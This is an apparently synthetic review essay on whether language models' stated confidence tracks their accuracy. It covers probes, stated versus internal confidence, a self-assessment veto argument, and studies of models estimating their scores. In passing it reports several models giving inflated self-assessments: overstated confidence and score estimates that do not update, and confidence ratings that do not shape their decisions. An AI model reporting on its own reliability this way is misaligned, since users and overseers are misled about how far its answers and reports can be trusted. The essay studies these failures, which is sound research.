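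DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that good calibration doesn't protect a user who can't see the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", anyone who takes the replies at face value will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling blames RLHF, because raters tend to favour confident replies over hedged ones, and proposes that models state answers plainly above 90% confidence, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and put their doubt first below 60%.

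A hedge of this kind is a confidence signal with a few levels. In case A, one wording for 0.9 and another for 0.6 would give the user the same information as the number. When there are more confidence levels than wordings, some wordings cover several levels, and the subject can matter again for the same reason it did with the tick in the app.

A model that declines to answer also gives the user information. If the model in case A declined every question on which its confidence was 0.6, the medical answers that reached users would be right 90% of the time, and the 34% error rate would be far too high for those answers. Real models separate their right answers from their wrong ones much less cleanly. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions. It got 63.7% right when it had to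 answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. So the 36% error rate from the forced-answer test would have been only about five points too high for the answers users saw.

### Information a model contains, uses and can report

A model may itself hold a confidence signal that doesn't affect what it reports. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines this possibility in AI agents that check their own work. In one example, an agent concludes by sound reasoning that a software library has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns, mistakenly in this case, that investigations like this one are usually defective. When it assesses its own work, the agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion. Epistemic akrasia is the philosophical term for believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

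Designers could prevent this with a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli takes the best defence of the veto from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio: someone who can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones does best to heed them all, as long as most are accurate. Telling them apart would seem to require noticing an error one has failed to notice.

Agolli replies that this argument treats an agent's sensitivity to its errors as a single thing, and separates three kinds of information. A system *contains* information if someone examining its internal states could recover it. It *uses* information if that information affects which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when challenged. Information is *available* to its self-assessment if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. A system could use information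 about its errors that isn't available to its self-assessment.

#### What models contain

Most of the evidence that models contain more information than they report comes from probes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They found that information about correctness was concentrated at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe at those tokens separated Mistral-7b-instruct's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True). On mathematics, the figures were 0.92 and 0.60.

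The probe's AUROC depended heavily on where the researchers placed it. At the last token of the reply, it was only 0.71 on trivia, lower than P(True)'s. On mathematics, simply using the probability of the least likely token in Llama 3 8B's answer gave an AUROC of 0.89, close to the probe's 0.95 and well above P(True)'s 0.59.

The probes rarely did better than token probabilities alone on a dataset they weren't trained on, except where the two datasets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues counted a probe as transferring to a new dataset even if it ranked the answers backwards, since a reversed ranking still contains information. But a reader can use a reversed signal only if she knows it is reversed in that domain. A probe trained on trivia is therefore not a ready-made confidence signal for the drug question.

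#### What models use

Kumaran and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o the option to decline, also tested whether confidence has a causal effect on that choice. They recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and on questions where it barely did, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations on 500 other questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often, with rates ranging from 7.0% to 66.5%.

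Internal confidence also seems to affect whether a model keeps an answer after someone disputes it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and that they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Agolli cites a sharp confidence threshold from this work, below which the model readily dropped its answer after contrary advice and above which it stopped doing so.

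This suggests that a user could learn something by challenging the model's "yes" and seeing whether the model changes its answer. But a model that sticks to its answers partly because it has already given them will also stick to some wrong ones.

#### What stated confidence reflects

Stated confidence is the self-assessment users can most easily get. In the four models Kumaran and colleagues tested in the 2026 study, its correlation with confidence from token probabilities was only 0.3 to 0.4. Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered predicted both measures, and once the researchers accounted for them, neither measure helped predict the other. Each measure therefore seems to reflect only part of a richer internal state.

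That state separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than token probabilities did, though, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62. Orgad and colleagues' probe did much better, perhaps because they placed it on the answer rather than before it.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence does follow. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before they were told that they had to choose between sending each answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities did not predict the choice better than they predicted correctness.

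In the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed from each rating the part that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the choice (a typical AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). When he instead removed from the token probabilities the part that the ratings could account for, the remainder predicted correctness at 0.69. So for these models, the stated rating adds little information about correctness beyond the token probabilities, and someone who sees only the rating misses a good deal of that information.

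The pattern is less clear in models that reason at length before answering. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole trace, so the probability of the final answer token reflects little of it. For a user of such a model, stated confidence may be the best signal available.

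If a rating mainly reflects how readily the model commits to an answer, it will be lower on medical questions only to the extent that the model commits less readily to medical answers. A model that commits as readily on drug interactions as on history would give both answers the same rating, as in case B, and the 34% would be a good reason to lower the rating for the drug answer.

#### Ratings that don't affect decisions

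A model can also state doubts that have no effect on its choices. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering at confidence c gains points on average if c is greater than (1 − c) × λ, or equivalently if c exceeds λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 0.91, and with a penalty of 100 it is 0.99. The models kept answering nearly everything as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

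Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models in their main comparison. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that the models' confidence ratings contain useful information that the models fail to act on.

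All ten scores were below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models' confidence ratings were far too high, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. A judge who ignored the ratings and used only each model's error rate on this exam would have declined every answer and done better. So an error rate can be more useful than a confidence signal if the signal is poorly calibrated enough.

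These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that confidence drives a model's choice to decline, but the prompts may explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", or gave them a threshold such as 80%, and the models declined more as the threshold rose. Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. They also caution that stated confidence is only a stand-in for a model's internal estimate, and that the internal estimate might fit the model's decisions better.

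### A thousand warnings

Agolli uses an invented example to show what a judge can lose by not having the internal signal. An agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and an evaluator whose warnings are right nine times in ten has flagged each one. So 900 come from unsound reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion gains a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving one up scores zero. With nothing else to go on, the agent should give up all 1,000, because keeping them would score −800.

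Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones, or 95 sound cases and 45 unsound ones. If the agent keeps only those 140 conclusions, it scores 50 points. About 68% of the conclusions it keeps are sound, compared with 10% of all the warned conclusions.

The evaluator's record, like the 34%, is an error rate for a whole class of cases. The signal adds a great deal to it, but the record also adds something to the signal. Suppose the signal appears at the same rates among conclusions that drew no warning, and that half of those conclusions are sound. A conclusion with the signal is then 95% likely to be sound if it drew no warning, but only 68% likely if it did, so a judge needs both the signal and the record. The signal could replace the record only if it were a number already lower for warned conclusions, as the confidence in case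 A is already lower on most medical questions.

Agolli also gives the general rule for when the signal justifies keeping a conclusion. Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are sound, v the gain from keeping a sound one and w the loss from keeping an unsound one. The signal must be more than

((1 − π) × w) / (π × v)

times as likely in sound cases as in unsound ones. Here that is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely. If keeping an unsound conclusion cost three times as much as a sound one gained, the requirement would be 27, and the agent should give up everything. The costs could easily be that unequal for a question about whether two drugs are safe together.

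A present-or-absent signal this good has an AUROC of 0.95. If the signal were present in 85% of sound cases and 15% of unsound ones, its AUROC would be 0.85, the same as Orgad and colleagues' probe on trivia. It would be only 5.7 times as likely in sound cases as in unsound ones, and keeping the conclusions that have it would lose 50 points. A graded signal with an AUROC of 0.85 might still pick out a few conclusions worth keeping, but the advantage in the example depends on an unusually good signal.

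#### A reliable assessment that is wrong when it matters

So far the self-assessment has been based only on the evaluator's record. Agolli then adds a cue available only to the self-assessment, such as the result of an imperfect check on the reasoning. This cue doesn't affect which conclusions the agent keeps.

| Internal signal | Assessment's cue | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
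| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | 97% |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | 56% |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | 0.4% |

The assessment can use only its cue. When the cue is present, 40 of 60 conclusions are sound, so it approves them all. When it is absent, 60 of 940 are sound, so it rejects them all. The assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, which looks like a good reason to let it overrule the agent.

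But a veto would change the outcome only where the assessment rejects a conclusion that the agent would keep. The assessment is wrong in 57 of these 101 cases, so the veto would cut the agent's score from 50 to 37. This is the reference class problem again. The right class is the cases in which the two disagree, and the assessment's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

The rejections are still useful for deciding what to check. Suppose a full check takes 0.2 points off the score, always reveals whether the reasoning is sound, and stops unsound reports. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would gain about 0.13 points each, and checking them first would gain 0.36. For the 39 conclusions that the assessment approves and the agent keeps, checking would lower the gain from 0.95 to 0.77. So the agent gains the most by keeping all 140 and checking only the disputed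 ones.

### When a judge loses nothing by not having the signal

Agolli's condition for relying on the assessment alone has the same form as the condition for ignoring the 34%. Let M be the information the self-assessment has, and R the information that determines which conclusions the agent keeps. The assessment's information is "screening" if

P(sound given R and M) = P(sound given M).

Agolli proves that this condition holds exactly when a judge who has only M keeps every conclusion that a judge with both R and M would keep, at every weighting of gains and losses. If R adds nothing, the two judges assign the same probability to each conclusion, so they make the same decisions. The probability given M alone is an average of the probabilities given M and each possible value of R, so if R makes any difference, at least one of those probabilities must be higher than the average. We can then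 choose gains and losses so that the break-even point, w / (v + w), falls between the average and that higher probability. When R takes that value, the judge with both keeps the conclusion and the judge with only M discards it.

In the example, a conclusion without the cue is 6% likely to be sound, or 56% likely if it has the signal. With equal gains and losses the break-even point is 50%, so the two judges disagree about conclusions that have only the signal. At other weightings they might agree about them. If the loss from an unsound conclusion is 1.5 times the gain from a sound one, the break-even point is 60%. The judge with both kinds of information then keeps only the 39 conclusions in the top row. The judge with only the cue keeps those and 21 others, and so discards nothing worth keeping. The theorem therefore has to cover every weighting.

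The proof holds for any M and R, so it also applies to the drug question, with M as the confidence signal and R as the domain. If the domain adds no information beyond the signal, as in case A, someone who reads only the signal never discards an answer she would keep if she also knew the domain, whatever the stakes. If the domain does add information, she will discard such an answer at some stakes. In case B, a service that read only the signal and showed only answers with at least a 95% chance of being right would discard everything at 0.9, including 500 history answers that are right 98% of the time.

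Now let M be the domain and R the signal, as for a user who knows the domain's error rate but sees only the answer. In case A, a pharmacy that required an 85% chance of being right would discard all 1,000 medical answers because they are right 66% of the time on average. It would therefore lose the 200 answers with 0.9 confidence, which are right 90% of the time.

Agolli doesn't claim that any current model has the structure in the example. The argument needs a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound, but the studies of internal signals measure whether answers are correct, and no study has measured a signal for soundness. The two can differ because sound reasoning from misleading information can reach a false conclusion, and bad reasoning can reach a true one. This matters less for the drug question, where the user wants to know whether the answer is right. The more important caveat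 is that no study has shown that, after a credible warning, a signal of this kind still guides which answers a model keeps while the model's self-assessment can't access it.

### Making the rating follow the signal

The obvious repair is to let the self-assessment use the confidence signal. In Agolli's example, it would then put the 101 disputed conclusions at 56% likely to be sound, approve them, and stop conflicting with the agent. It could also work without the signal by using the rate at which conclusions the agent kept have turned out to be sound. Independence allows this because that rate comes from comparing past conclusions with the facts.

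Rewarding a model for agreement between its answers and its ratings is a poor substitute for grading outcomes. Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions. In each, the agent keeps 140 and the assessment rejects all 140. In one group 95 of the 140 are sound, and in the other 45 are. If the score is the number of sound conclusions kept minus the number of unsound ones, a veto lowers it from 50 to zero in the first group and raises it from −50 to zero in the second. The pattern of conflict is the same in both groups, so only graded outcomes can show whether the answers or the ratings should change.

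Steyvers and colleagues used graded outcomes in this way to train GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence more accurately. They measured how often its sampled answers to each training question agreed, looked up how accurate it was at that level of agreement, added a little noise, and trained the model to state the result as its confidence. After training, it could give in a single reply an estimate that had previously taken many samples. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

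The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.20, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 on the kinds of question the model had trained on. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.18. One possible reason is that a model can repeat a popular misconception very consistently, so the same level of agreement between its answers goes with lower accuracy there than on trivia. If eight matching answers out of ten correspond to 80% accuracy on trivia but 60% on clinical questions, a model trained on trivia will state 80% for both. Its rating then accurately reflects how often its answers agree, but the user still needs its error rate on clinical questions.

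## What models do when they estimate or are told their error rates

A developer who knows the 34% error rate could put it in the model's prompt and let the model revise its own confidence. The model could revise by the right amount only if it had an accurate estimate of the error rate its confidence already implied.

### Two estimates of the same score

Suppose a model states its confidence in each of 1,000 medical answers. The sum of those confidences is the number it should expect to get right, even if its errors tend to cluster. If its mean confidence is 0.75, that number is 750. If evaluators also ask how many of the 1,000 it will get right and it answers 660, the two estimates are inconsistent.

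This would affect how the model responds to the 34%. In case B, a model that had already predicted 660 correct answers would keep its 0.9, although that is too high, because the figure matches its prediction. In case A, a model that had predicted 800 would respond to the higher-than-predicted error rate by lowering ratings that were already correct.

There is some reason to expect such contradictions, because improving one kind of confidence report may not improve another. Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, but this didn't help it rate its confidence in single answers. Its calibration error on MetaMedQA's clinical questions was 0.23 before the training and 0.27 after, a difference that could be chance.

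Psychologists have found a similar contradiction in people. In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options. The volunteers rated their confidence in each answer and regularly estimated how many of the last 50 they had got right. Their confidence in single answers was well above their accuracy, but their estimated totals were nearly correct.

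The three psychologists explained this with two reference classes. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as which one has a team in the top football league. Her confidence is the share of such pairs in which the cue points to the larger city, which she learned from cities in general. Quiz writers tend to pick questions on which the usual cues fail, so her confidence is too high. She estimates her total from her scores on earlier quizzes, which already reflect the trick questions. The theory predicts that on a random sample of questions, overconfidence should disappear and people should underestimate their totals because they still expect tricks. Both happened when the volunteers were tested on randomly drawn pairs of cities.

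Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence, because they had found it on some attributes when people compared randomly chosen American states. They suggested that people judging a single answer attend to how strongly the evidence points one way and neglect background facts, such as how often they are right about similar questions, and that estimating their total number of correct answers brings those facts to mind. Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise, which is a third explanation of overconfidence on hard quizzes, though noise doesn't by itself explain why people's estimates of their totals were more accurate.

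The rating scale may also contribute. When a question has two options, the lowest confidence people can report in an answer is 50%, but their estimate of how many they got right can go down to zero. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), 110 people answered 22 two-option trivia questions and then estimated, on average, that they had got 9.69 right. Their confidence ratings must have implied at least 11 correct answers, so the two estimates differed by at least 1.3 questions.

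Four chatbots each took the same quiz 100 times. The article compares their estimated total scores with their actual scores, but not with their mean confidence ratings. The supplement gives mean confidence for each question, so this comparison is possible.

### Predicting a score and estimating it afterwards

Cash and colleagues gave people and chatbots a few practice questions, then the correct answers. The participants predicted their score on the main quiz, took it without feedback, and then estimated how many questions they had got right. A second quiz had 30 questions about an unnamed American university, ten in each of three categories. Participants estimated their score in each category separately, again before and after answering. The table gives each figure as a share of the questions.

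| Quiz | Who | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | People | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 78% |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 64% | 68% |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| University | People | 52% | 60% | 56% |
| University | GPT-4o | 54% | 76% | 76% |
| University | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 59% | 67% |
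| University | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 63% | 68% |
| University | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47% | 60% | 58% |

GPT-4o estimated its score at about three quarters on both quizzes, before and after taking them, and each estimate was 15 to 22 points too high. Gemini's predictions were also too high, and its estimates after each quiz were higher still. Cash and colleagues conclude that most of the models failed to learn from experience, with Haiku as a possible exception. That seems a little harsh for these two quizzes, because the chatbots weren't given scores during the main rounds and the only new information they had was the questions and their own answers.

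An earlier test, in which models had to recognise 20 quick sketches, gives stronger evidence. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted it would get 10.03 right, got an average of 0.93, and afterwards estimated it had got 14.40. With accuracy that low, it probably got all five practice sketches wrong and saw the correct answers before making its prediction. A prediction of 10 could still be reasonable. If Gemini initially expected 80% accuracy and gave that expectation the weight of about eight past answers, five failures would lower it to 50%. But nothing that happened after the prediction justified raising it to 14.40.

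An accurate estimate of the total also doesn't show that a model's confidence in single answers is informative. On the trivia quiz, Haiku's final estimate was only two points too high, but the AUROC of its ratings was 0.48, no better than chance. Sonnet underestimated its total but had the best AUROC of the four, 0.65. If told its actual total, Haiku could have corrected its estimate, but its ratings still wouldn't have helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

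### Models that see their own successes and failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a stronger test, in which models saw their own results, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts, each to write one Python function. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Before each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had succeeded. The full record stayed in its context for later contracts.

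The researchers took 271 tasks that all the tested models could solve and 193 that none could. They built one series for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so every contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. (They swapped out some tasks for two models released later.)

Every model's average stated chance of success was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's average barely moved. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average fell somewhat, and the share of contracts it accepted fell much further, to about half by the fifth contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned far more at the end than at the start.

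A model can reasonably keep its estimate above 50%. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier results. After four successes in eight contracts, it should be at (8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 0.67. A model also sees results only for the contracts it accepts, and these are better than its true record. If half the tasks are solvable, a model that accepts 90% of the solvable ones and 70% of the unsolvable ones will succeed on 56% of those it accepts. So Sonnet 3.5's partial drop could be close to a correct revision. GPT-4.1 would be right not to revise its initial estimate only if it had very strong reasons for it, and that estimate was wrong.

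The models' discrimination changed little. Over the nine contracts, AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several smaller ones, which is roughly what a log-odds shift would produce. Such a shift can also explain the profits. An overconfident model with an AUROC of 0.64 might accept 96% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones, earning about 3 cents per contract. If it lowers its confidence until it accepts 60% and 40%, it earns about 10 cents, even though it is no better at distinguishing the tasks it can do from those it can't.

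The result is hard to interpret, however, because the models were told in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing showed that they had been overconfident and should be more careful. That is false for a calibrated model, which fails on one in five of the tasks it rates at 0.8. Every model in the study started out overconfident, so a model that followed this instruction would look as if it were learning. The experiment therefore can't show what a model does when it fails as often as it expected.

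The researchers also allowed no reasoning before the model gave its confidence, since a reasoning model might solve the task first. A model that could work through the arithmetic might revise better. But in another of their experiments, where ten models repaired software over many steps and restated their confidence after each one, the reasoning models were no better than the others, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

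#### A record from another subject

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave models a more informative record. Each model first answered 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and stated its confidence in each answer. The scoring rule gave the highest average score for honest confidence. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer gained 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. A model that is right 66% of the time would average about 7 points per question if it always stated 0.9, and about 16 if it always stated 0.66.

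The researchers then put the whole record before each new question, including the running accuracy, the running mean confidence, and an "overconfident" label if the mean confidence was more than five points above the accuracy. This gave the model its confidence gap, which it would have had to guess from 34% alone.

The table gives the effect of the record alone, averaged over academic, trivia and mathematics questions.

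| Model | Calibration error before | With the record | AUROC before | With the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |

Calibration error fell in every model, but on average by only about a tenth, from 0.311 to 0.279. The average Brier score was still 0.288, worse than the 0.25 from always giving a confidence of 0.5. The models needed a much larger correction, but it isn't clear that the information they had justified one, since a gap on common misconceptions is weak evidence about a gap on arithmetic.

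The record also changed how the models' confidence ranked their answers. The AUROC rose in the two models with very poor confidence signals and fell in the two with fairly good ones. It fell in those same two when Fang and colleagues added the record to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. A uniform log-odds shift would have left the AUROC unchanged, so the good signals lost some of their information about individual answers. Part of this may be due to changes in the answers themselves, because the models answered each question again with the record in the prompt. The Brier scores of the two models with the better signals still fell slightly, so the improvement in their overall level of confidence slightly outweighed the loss in ranking.

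#### Confidence can also move for no good reason

A model that lowers its confidence when told its error rate is high hasn't necessarily understood what that rate means. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and found that telling a model to answer as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age changed its stated confidence in line with stereotypes but didn't change its accuracy. A model told that it gets 34% of medical questions wrong might lower its confidence in the same way, because the statement describes a mediocre doctor.

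The three models' confidence was also less sensitive to difficulty than people's is. Asking for confidence in a separate prompt, before asking for the answer, reduced overconfidence and made confidence respond more to difficulty. So changing the prompt can make confidence more accurate without any information about past errors, and an experiment on error rates needs to separate the effect of that information from the effect of the prompt.

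### The experiment that is missing

A search found no published experiment that gave a model its true error rate by subject and measured how its confidence changed on each question. Barkan and colleagues' record covers one kind of task, and Fang and colleagues' comes from a different subject than the questions that follow. The closest prompt is in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), where a judge sees graded examples of a named model's past answers and estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. The prompt doesn't include the model's error rate for the subject.

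Researchers could easily run the experiment. They would have a model answer about 1,000 recent questions in each of several subjects and record its confidence in each answer. They would grade half of each subject to find the model's accuracy and mean confidence. With 500 questions, the measured gap between accuracy and mean confidence would typically be within about 0.02 of the true gap, which is close enough to tell case A from case B. They would then show the model the other half of the questions with its original answers and ask for its confidence again. Because the answers stay fixed, any change in the scores would come from the change in confidence.

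The model would rate each answer under several conditions, each in a fresh conversation:

- with no information about its record, to measure how much ratings change when someone simply asks again;
- with its true error rate for the subject;
- with its true error rate and its mean confidence for the subject;
- with the error rate that its mean confidence already implies, which should change nothing;
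- with an invented error rate, higher or lower than the true one, to see how strongly it responds to the number itself;
- with a vague remark that it is good or bad at the subject.

The hypothetical models illustrate each kind of response. The table gives their revised ratings for medical answers first rated 0.9 and 0.6, with the resulting Brier score in medicine.

| Response to the 34% | Case A | Brier score | Case B | Brier score |
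|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.207 |
| Move halfway to 0.66 | 0.78 and 0.63 | 0.214 | 0.78 and 0.63 | 0.208 |
| Replace the rating with 0.66 | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.224 | 0.66 and 0.66 | 0.224 |
| Correct for the gap | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.84 and 0.48 | 0.199 |

In both cases, moving halfway does slightly worse than ignoring the error rate, but the mean confidence might not show this. In case B, moving halfway lowers the mean from 0.75 to 0.705, which looks like progress towards 0.66. Researchers would therefore have to compare the ratings question by question.

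If a model responds correctly to its error rate only when the prompt also includes its mean confidence, it is missing information that a developer can easily supply. If it lowers its ratings even when the error rate matches its mean confidence, the developer should keep the error rate out of the prompt and apply any correction to the ratings afterwards.
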